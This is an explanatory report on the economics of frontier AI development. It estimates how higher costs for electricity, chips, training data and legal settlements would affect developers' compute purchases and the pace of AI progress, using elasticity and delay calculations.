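# Does raising the cost of frontier AI slow its progress or only make it more expensive?

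## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are probably the five with the most computing power. Their work is expensive and becoming more so. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP. More expensive electricity, stricter permits, payments for the text and images used to train models, or lawsuits over that material could raise the cost further. Some people who study the industry expect developers to pay the higher costs and continue at the same pace. Others expect them to end up with less computing power and to improve their models more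 slowly.

### What a frontier developer buys

A frontier developer buys AI chips and the servers that hold them, electricity, data center buildings, training data, staff time, and legal cover, meaning the licenses, lawyers and settlements that let it use the data. Chips are the most important physical input, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. For power, companies connect to the grid or build their own plants, and they often do both for the same site, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

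OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When power or chips become more expensive, the two labs pay more only to the extent that their cloud providers raise the rent. Google and Meta own most of the hardware they use, so they pay the increase directly.

Epoch AI estimates, from reports in The Information, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing power for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Chips, electricity and buildings aren't listed separately because the price of renting computing power covers them.

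Computing power in AI is usually called compute. It can be measured by the number of operations performed, in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Compute can also be measured by the chips available, in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier.

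Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is the operations used to train one model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before and between the large training runs. Inference compute is used to run the finished models for users, which brings in the revenue.

Because a developer can shift compute among these uses, a shortage is hard to see from outside. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, expected that a developer whose total stock of compute was growing more slowly could still enlarge its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Experiments would lose compute first, and developers need them to make algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If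 a new model uses twice the operations of the last one and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is six times as large.

### Prices, limits and delays

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. Suppose the rent on AI chips rises by 10 percent and a developer responds by renting 5 percent fewer. Its elasticity of demand is −0.5, and its bill goes up by about 4.5 percent. A developer with an elasticity of zero keeps every chip and pays 10 percent more, so the increase only raises its costs. A developer with a fixed dollar budget has an elasticity of about −1. It spends the same amount and rents roughly 9 percent fewer chips.

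A higher price leaves the buyer that choice, but a quantity limit does not, because it is a rule or shortage that caps how much anyone can get at any price. A law against new data centers would be a quantity limit. The wait for a grid connection works in much the same way. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Chip production has limits of this kind too. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. More money can move that supply from one buyer to another, but it cannot increase the total until someone builds new factories.

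A quantity limit often appears as a higher price. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which You attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for a tight supply. Either company could pay more to get more chips, but that left fewer for everyone else, so the industry as a whole could not increase its supply this way.

A one-time delay also differs from a lower rate of growth. A delay moves the whole path of progress later by a fixed interval, so a developer that loses six months to a permit stays six months behind its old path. With a lower growth rate, the gap keeps widening. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and now grows twofold, every milestone takes twice as long to reach, so one that was two years away arrives in four years and one that was five years away arrives in ten. Edelman and Ho forecast this second kind of slowdown. They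 estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing its returns. On that assumption, the first trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035, whereas the existing trend would put it in 2030.

### How fast inputs and capabilities are growing

Any slowdown has to be measured against already steep trends. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard as of November 2026. Chip performance per dollar is in constant 2025 dollars.

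| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | +14 points | none (linear) |

The first, second and fourth rows are consistent. Spending that grows 3.5 times, on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, buys about 5.2 times the compute. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from higher spending, and the rest from better chips. The match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times for training compute. There is also little data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs after early 2025.

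The gap between the first row and the third matters more here. Training runs cannot keep growing 5 times a year on a chip supply that grows 2.5 times a year unless they last longer or take a rising share of the world's chips. There is still room for that. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. But if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, a 20 percent share becomes about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production.

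Capability is harder to measure than compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which uses statistics developed in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams. It uses the results of models that took the same benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader with 166. The units are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not twice as good as one with 80, but the index is useful for comparing rates of progress. The frontier has gained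 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before answering, while models without that ability have gained 6 points a year.

The other common measure is the time horizon, from the evaluator METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with 50 percent success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure does not cover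 work in general. METR also warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon is a better guide to the trend up to early 2026 than to the newest models.

### Two views of what a cost increase does

On one view, rich firms will pay, move or economize, and the frontier will advance about as fast as before. The case that they can pay has become stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that buildout and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on frontier compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues take a similar view of electricity. In their financial model, a company should accept at least double the US power price to open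 its data center a year sooner. Ho, Edelman, You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in a December 2025 newsletter, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

The claim that firms will move comes up most often in the American debate over a moratorium on new data centers. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) predicted that a ban would send investment abroad, and pointed to projects already under way in the Nordic countries and India. Donald Kimball, in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, argued that a moratorium would not slow AI development. These are predictions by opponents of the policy, but moving is technically feasible, since training and running language models seldom require a data center near its users. As for economizing, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times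 in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

On the opposing view, budgets and available compute already limit progress, so higher costs slow it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most exact version of this view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, training compute raises the time horizon directly, and experiment compute raises it by producing better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. This result depends on the assumption, which they call contestable, that compute rather than the labor of researchers (human or AI) sets the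 pace of algorithmic progress.

You argues from budgets. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout, so You thinks frontier compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year unless AI transforms the economy. You expects growth to slow rather than stop. Others stress supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) observed that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the power sector's ability to serve data centers as the biggest risk to their expected growth. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to impose such a limit deliberately. In March 2026 Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium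 Act*, presented their bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Edelman and Ho helped write both the case that power is a lesser bottleneck and the case that compute growth will slow. The two are consistent, because electricity may be affordable while compute as a whole stays scarce. The opposing view does not distinguish between two situations in which a cost increase has different effects. If buyers have a fixed budget, a 10 percent rise in price means about 9 percent less compute. But a tax on chips may leave the total unchanged when the limit is chip supply, because buyers have already bid the price up to what the chips are worth to them, so the tax comes mostly out of the seller's margin. Evidence that compute is scarce therefore does not yet show that making it more expensive slows progress.

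### From a cost to a capability

A cost increase affects what frontier models can do only through a series of steps. The effects of these steps multiply, so if any one is close to zero, the final effect is small.

1. How large a share of the bill is the input? If electricity were a tenth of the cost of compute, a 50 percent rise in its price would add 5 percent to the whole.
2. Can the buyer pay? A hyperscaler can draw on profits from its other businesses, while a developer that borrows depends on what lenders believe about its future revenue.
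3. How much compute do buyers still get once they have paid? This turns on whether supply can expand, and how soon.
4. Does the work move to a place where the increase does not apply, and how much time does the move take?
5. Do developers get more out of each chip? Greater efficiency can offset a higher price, but it also invites more use. Axios describes the cost of compute falling while usage rises faster, so that total spending keeps climbing, a pattern that economists call the Jevons paradox.
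6. How much does capability depend on compute? This is an elasticity too: the percentage change in, say, the time horizon when training compute changes by one percent and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the trends of 2019 to 2025 that it has been constant. They also tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their methods. The results broadly agreed, with some leveling off among the largest models, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

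## How much of the bill is energy, data and legal claims

Electricity, training data and legal claims have so far cost much less than chips, though a bad outcome in court could make legal claims much larger.

### What a gigawatt of computing costs each year

Epoch AI models a typical AI data center that a US hyperscaler owns and runs, with enough power for 1 gigawatt (GW) of Nvidia GB200 NVL72 servers. The modeled site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. An earlier version by Amelia Michael, for a 100-megawatt site with older H100 servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt. Both estimates are stylized, and a real site's cost could differ a good deal depending on its location, financing and choice of servers.

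The owner spends most of the money before the site opens, so Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs. It multiplies each price by a capital recovery factor, which is the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to replace the asset and pay investors their required return. For an asset that lasts n years, with a required return of r, the standard formula is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. At 0.24, a billion dollars of servers costs $240 million a year.

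Servers and networking are by far the largest part of the bill. Their cost can be estimated from how the total changes with their lifespan. Epoch AI's total is about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The recovery factor, which is the fraction of the purchase price charged each year, differs by about 0.2 between those lifespans at any plausible rate of return, so the $6 billion gap implies equipment that cost about $30 billion. At a factor of 0.24, that is about $7 billion a year. Epoch AI's totals are rounded, so the true figure could be nearer $6 billion, which gives a range of roughly 70 to 85 percent of the yearly bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) similarly puts chips and other gear at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. Memory made up 63 percent of spending on chip components at the end of 2025, by Epoch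 AI's estimate, so a rise in memory prices affects a much larger part of the bill than a rise in power prices.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's inputs are enough to calculate the electricity bill. The equipment draws an average of 71 percent of its 1 GW maximum, and cooling and power distribution add 14 percent to that draw. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices weighted by where data centers are.

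- Energy used: 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours
- Cost: 7.09 billion × $0.0834 = about $590 million a year
- Share of the bill: $590 million / $8.5 billion = 7 percent

Doubling the price of electricity adds about 7 percent to the cost of running the data center. At the current rate, chip performance per dollar improves enough in two months to offset that increase on newly bought equipment.

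Electricity remains a modest share of the bill under harsher assumptions. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon puts electricity at about $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure matches a site running at full power all year, with no overhead. Using it in Epoch AI's model instead of the $590 million would make electricity 14 percent of the bill.

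*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that wholesale electricity in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76 percent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Wholesale power is only part of what a customer pays, but even a 76 percent rise in the full price would have raised the data center's yearly cost by only about 5 percent.

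The lifespan of the chips affects the yearly bill more than the price of power does. If the chips last three years, the bill is $13 billion and electricity falls to 4.5 percent of it. If they last seven, the bill is $7 billion and electricity's share rises to 8.4 percent. The $6 billion difference is ten times the cost of electricity. An owner who expects to replace chips quickly therefore has less reason to worry about power prices and more reason to get the chips running as soon as possible.

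Epoch AI's model assumes that all power comes from the grid, but many AI companies now build gas turbines at their sites because grid connections take too long. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Turbines move part of the energy bill into the capital bill. Suppose that turbines for a 1 GW site cost $2 billion and last as long as the buildings. At a factor of 0.13, they add $260 million a year, or 3 percent. If the gas costs as much as the grid power it replaces, turbines and fuel together make up about 10 percent of the bill. The site's energy costs then depend on gas prices instead of electricity prices, and a doubling of the gas price would again add about 7 percent.

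Taxes on equipment could matter nearly as much as power prices. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax because most states exempt data center equipment. If a state ended its exemption and charged 6 percent on $30 billion of servers and networking, the owner would pay $1.8 billion up front, equivalent to about $430 million a year, or 5 percent of the bill. A 73 percent rise in the price of electricity would add the same amount.

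### Chips, staff and energy in a developer's costs

A developer also pays researchers and engineers, so electricity is a smaller share of its costs than of a data center's. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full cost split for four models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It charges each model for the value its chips lost while in use, assuming that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in a year. To include experiments and failed attempts, it multiplies the compute of the final training run by between 1.2 and 4. It estimates staff costs from the developers' published contributor lists and industry pay data.

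| Share of development cost | Counting staff equity | Leaving equity out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff share is the least certain of the three. For three of the models, the median assumption was that each contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project. Gemini Ultra had 941 listed contributors, and 428 of them were assumed to have spent only about 1 percent of their time on it. Cottier and colleagues warned against applying the staff share to later models. They also left out the cost of acquiring data, so their split doesn't show how a rise in data prices would affect the total.

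The sums have become much larger since then. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, at $90 million. Anthropic alone recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue of $16.286 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion, of which compute was about 53 percent. Epoch AI estimated that compute was 70 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025. The two percentages come from different kinds of source and may count staff equity differently, so the apparent fall is weak evidence of a trend.

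OpenAI's accounts are harder to divide. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited statements. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), close to half of that year's $34 billion in spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI has other compute suppliers too.

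If compute is 53 to 70 percent of a developer's costs and electricity is 7 percent of the cost of compute, electricity is 4 to 5 percent of the total. That is within the range Cottier and colleagues found for much smaller models. The share is probably a little lower for a developer that rents its compute, because the rent also covers the cloud company's profit.

### Settlements and licenses for training data

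The largest payment for training data so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to settle, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some objectors had argued that the settlement was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

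The settlement equals 22 percent of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, the year of the agreement. But by Tully's account, Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the same amount would have covered less than four weeks of compute. The settlement is also a one-time payment, whereas Anthropic pays for compute continuously.

There is no sign that the settlement led Anthropic to buy less compute. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took on $5 billion of short-term compute, more than three times the settlement. That turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which cites the company's amended prospectus. OpenAI, meanwhile, told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute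 bill of about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The increase is about 170 times Anthropic's settlement.

Licenses have cost less than settlements. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, the agreement would equal 0.15 percent of OpenAI's 2025 spending, and fifty agreements of that size would equal about 7 percent.

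These sums are low partly because the law has so far favored developers on training itself. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic was liable for how it got the books but could keep training on books it acquired lawfully. Other courts may decide differently, and the authors' suit was one of dozens. According to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus defends both its acquisition and its use of training data as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The prospectus also warns investors that the issue is unsettled and that the company could face copyright liability.

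A defeat at trial could cost far more than a settlement. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. For 482,000 books, the maximum would have been about $72 billion, more than seven times everything Anthropic spent in 2025. A jury might have awarded much less, since the ordinary minimum is $750 per work, or about $360 million in total. That range gives a company good reason to settle, and the settlement figure of $3,000 a book is a poor guide to what a court would have ordered.

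### Claims by states and users

Claims over harm to users could become larger than copyright claims. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

Meta's experience with similar claims over social media is the closest guide to what such cases might cost. In 2026, Meta agreed to settle with a group of attorneys general over the safety of young users. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, puts the payments at about $18 billion over ten years, depending in part on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. A settlement of that size would average $1.8 billion a year, about 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 costs.

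In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a separate, even larger penalty of $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty works out to about $580 per violation. It could have been nearly $220 billion in total. Penalties counted this way grow with the number of users, regardless of how much a developer spends on compute. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, so even a small penalty per user could exceed OpenAI's yearly spending.

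Meta's response suggests that a rich company pays legal claims out of profit and keeps building. The youth-safety settlement reduced its third-quarter operating income by about $10 billion. Meta still raised the lower end of its planned 2026 capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion. The evidence is limited because the New Mexico order came only hours before Meta announced those plans. Meta also has an advertising business to cover these costs, which a developer such as Anthropic does not.

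### Court orders that stop a model or dataset

Besides awarding money, a court can forbid a company to use a dataset or order it to delete a model trained on one. In a 2021 precedent from outside frontier AI, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. An order like that is a quantity limit, because the developer cannot pay a fine to keep using the model.

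The compute needed to train a replacement would cost a developer less than the lost sales. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same holds for Anthropic, all its final training runs in 2025 cost about $1 billion or less. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An order that took all its models off the market for a month would cost it more than $5 billion in revenue, and competitors could win its customers during that month.

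Whether an order strictly limits a developer depends on who can lift it. Copyright owners can sell permission, so a ban on using a publisher's books may end in a license, at a price that reflects how much the developer stands to lose. Licensing is harder when hundreds of thousands of owners each have to agree. A regulator that orders a company to delete a model can't sell it permission to keep the model, so the developer has to retrain without the disputed data. This causes a one-time delay, or a lasting loss of capability if the developer can't find substitute data.

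### What doubling each input would add

The table below uses a developer that spends $34 billion a year, 53 percent of it on compute. The total matches both OpenAI's costs in 2025 and twice Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, and the compute share is Anthropic's. The figures assume that cloud companies pass on their higher costs in full and that the developer buys the same amount as before. The last three rows assume each payment recurs every year. Some rows overlap, so they do not add up to 100 percent.

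| Input | Yearly cost | Added to total cost if it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking, including chips | $13–15 billion | 37–45% |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion | 4% |
| Buildings, maintenance and other data center costs | $1–4 billion | 4–12% |
| Staff and all other costs outside compute | $16 billion | 47% |
| A copyright settlement the size of Anthropic's | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| A license the size of News Corp's | $0.05 billion | 0.15% |
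| A state settlement the size of Meta's | $1.8 billion | 5% |

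## From a higher price to less compute

When compute becomes more expensive, a developer can keep buying the same amount, keep its spending the same and get less, or cancel some of its plans. The effect on the whole industry also depends on chip makers, who may have to lower their prices to sell everything they can produce.

### Three kinds of buyer

Leaving out the minus sign, a buyer that keeps its quantity fixed has an elasticity of 0, and one that keeps its budget fixed has an elasticity of 1. A buyer that cancels projects has an elasticity above 1, because it cuts its purchases so much that its total spending falls. The table shows how each would respond to a 50 percent rise in the price of compute, using 2 as an example elasticity for the buyer that cancels projects.

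| Buyer | Elasticity | Change in compute | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | 0 | none | +50% |
| Fixed budget | 1 | −33% | none |
| Cancels projects | 2 | −56% | −33% |

Developers are most likely to buy the same amount of compute despite a higher price in the short run. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and an owner who has already paid for the land, power connection and servers gains little by stopping halfway. Developers also keep buying when compute earns far more than it costs. If a gigawatt brings in $15 billion a year and costs $8.5 billion, an extra $600 million for electricity does not change the decision to build.

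Budgets are fixed when someone sets the sum in advance, for example investors in a funding round or a board approving a yearly capital plan. Developers are likely to cancel projects when many of them are close to breaking even. Suppose a developer plans ten data centers of the same size and expects two of them to barely break even. A 10 percent price increase would make those two unprofitable. If the developer drops them, it buys 20 percent fewer chips and spends 12 percent less than planned.

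A simple model of a race suggests that competition doesn't turn every developer into a fixed-quantity buyer, even though none of them wants to fall behind. In the model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy compute at a set price and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows as a power of compute, X^β, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's combined performance. The winner receives a prize of fixed value, unless a disaster occurs.

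Jensen and colleagues solve the full model by computer, but without the safety part a short calculation is enough for two identical developers. The first developer chooses its compute X₁ to maximize its expected profit:

X₁^β / (X₁^β + X₂^β) − rX₁

Here r is the price of compute, X₂ is the rival's compute, and the prize is worth 1. When neither developer can do better by changing how much compute it buys, each spends rX = β/4. This amount does not depend on the price, so each developer behaves as if it had a fixed budget.

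In this model, rivalry keeps spending up when chips become more expensive, but developers still buy less compute. If β is 0.5, each developer spends an eighth of the value of the prize, whatever chips cost. If the price doubles for both, each buys half as much compute and still has an even chance of winning. If the price rises by 50 percent for only one of them, that developer buys 34 percent less compute and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 percent. Its rival buys about 1 percent less.

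The result depends on the prize being fixed. If a developer has no rivals and its revenue grows with the square root of its compute, it buys chips until the last one just pays for itself, and its elasticity of demand for compute is 2. Rivalry can also fix the quantity of chips a developer buys. If customers use only the best AI model and a competitor has already bought its chips, a developer has to match that purchase or lose its customers. It will pay a much higher price to keep them, but it will leave the race if the chips cost more than those customers are worth. The economic model can't show this exit because its set of developers is fixed.

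### How long a delay the increase causes

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the price of compute then rises once by a fraction x. If the developer's elasticity is e, its compute is divided by (1 + x)^e. After that, it grows at the same rate as before. The delay d is the time that growth needs to make up the loss, so g^d = (1 + x)^e. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

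delay in years = e × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

The table applies the formula to a buyer with a fixed budget, for whom e is 1. The 7 percent increase is roughly how much a data center's yearly cost rises when the price of electricity doubles.

| One-time increase in the cost of compute | Compute growing 5× a year | Compute growing 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15 days | 27 days |
| 50% | 3 months | 5 months |

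These delays are short because compute is growing so fast. The same cost increase causes a longer delay when growth is slower, as the last column shows. The faster rate is how quickly the compute used in frontier training runs is growing, and the slower rate is the growth in chip sales. The slower rate is the better guide once frontier developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips.

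The delay is proportional to the elasticity, so a buyer with an elasticity of 0.5 loses half as much time as the table shows, and one with an elasticity of 2 loses twice as much. The formula gives only the delay in compute. How far capabilities fall behind depends on how closely they follow compute.

A cost that rises every year, by contrast, lowers the growth rate of compute. Suppose a developer spends what it had planned, but the cost of compute rises by 20 percent a year relative to its existing trend. If its compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 5 each year, it now grows by a factor of about 4.2 (5 / 1.2). After five years the developer has 60 percent less compute than it would have had, and it reaches the level it would have had by then about eight months late. If its compute would have grown by a factor of only 2.5 each year, the factor falls to about 2.1 and the delay is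 about one year and three months.

Electricity could hardly cause an increase like that. It makes up 7 percent of the bill, so its price would have to almost quadruple in the first year alone to raise the cost of compute by 20 percent. More expensive hardware could cause it, although chip performance per dollar has been improving by 49 percent a year. A 20 percent yearly price increase would reduce that improvement to 24 percent.

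### Who pays when chip supply is fixed

The delay formula assumes that buyers face the whole price increase. When chips are scarce, sellers may absorb much of it, whether it comes from a tax on chips or from more expensive power. A buyer will pay only so much for a chip and the power to run it, so if power becomes more expensive, the buyer offers less for the chip. The chip maker earns more by accepting the lower offer than by leaving chips unsold, so it sells the same number as before.

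Suppose the price of electricity doubles for Epoch AI's 1 GW data center, adding about $590 million a year, and buyers will not pay more in total. They then have that much less to spend on hardware each year, equivalent to cutting the $30 billion purchase price by about $2.5 billion, or 8 percent. If the hardware price falls by that much, chip designers and their suppliers lose the money, and buyers get as much compute as before.

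Supply is usually neither completely fixed nor unlimited. Let S be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. If costs rise for all buyers, the amount they buy falls as though their elasticity were:

e × S / (e + S)

If S is 0, the amount of compute does not fall. If S is very large, the buyers' own elasticity determines the result, as in the delay formula. If e and S are both 1, the combined figure is 0.5, and buyers and sellers share the increase about equally. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 50 percent rise in its cost then causes a delay of six or seven weeks instead of three months.

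The argument that supply is fixed is weaker over longer periods. Chip makers may be unable to change this year's output, but they can respond to lower prices by building fewer factories. Supply then grows more slowly in later years, and buyers get less compute than they otherwise would. If the cost increase were large enough to push the price of a chip below the cost of making it, output would fall much sooner.

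The argument also fails when only some buyers face the increase. If one country raises the cost of running data centers, buyers elsewhere have no reason to pay less for chips. Chip makers can sell to them at the old price, so developers in the first country lose compute while the world total stays the same.

Chips already in use are another exception. Their owners have already paid for them, so power is a large part of the cost of keeping them running. An owner will switch off an old chip if its power costs more than its work is worth. The total compute in use then falls even if sales of new chips do not.

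Long-term contracts can keep the seller's price from adjusting, and so can a chip maker that rations its chips at a price below what buyers would pay. In both cases the buyer pays for the more expensive power, but it still takes the chips as long as they are worth more to it than they cost to buy and run.

The closest measurements come from other kinds of equipment. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, studied tax credits for business investment, which have the opposite effect of a cost increase. A 10 percent credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so sellers received roughly a third to two-thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted several years. It was largest for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports, so the finding is relevant to AI chips. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of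 about 1.

Economists dispute this finding. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) argues that the tax incentives were correlated with changes in equipment makers' costs. Once the analysis controls for those costs, the link between incentives and prices disappears. The logic of fixed supply is sound, but it is uncertain how much of a cost increase AI chip makers would absorb.

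### How research spending responds to its cost

Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, studied how companies in nine countries changed their research and development (R&D) between 1979 and 1997 when tax rules made it cheaper or more expensive. For each country and year, they calculated the user cost of R&D, which is the return a project must earn before tax to be worth doing. It depends on tax rates, credits, interest rates and how fast the research loses its value. They then examined how company-funded R&D in each country changed as the user cost there rose or fell relative to the other countries.

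Their estimates imply that a 10 percent increase in cost reduces R&D by a little over 1 percent in the first year and by nearly 10 percent in the long run. Companies make about 15 percent of the remaining change each year, so they take more than four years to make half of it. For a developer whose compute grows fivefold each year, a 50 percent cost increase would cause a delay of only 13 days at the first-year elasticity of 0.14, and almost three months at the long-run elasticity.

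Most of the large changes in the data made R&D cheaper, but in 1983 Canada replaced two tax credits with a less generous one, which raised the cost of R&D by 37 percent. R&D as a share of output fell by 12 percent, while a forecast that ignored the tax change would have predicted a rise of about 1 percent. Companies cut back, but by much less than the cost had risen.

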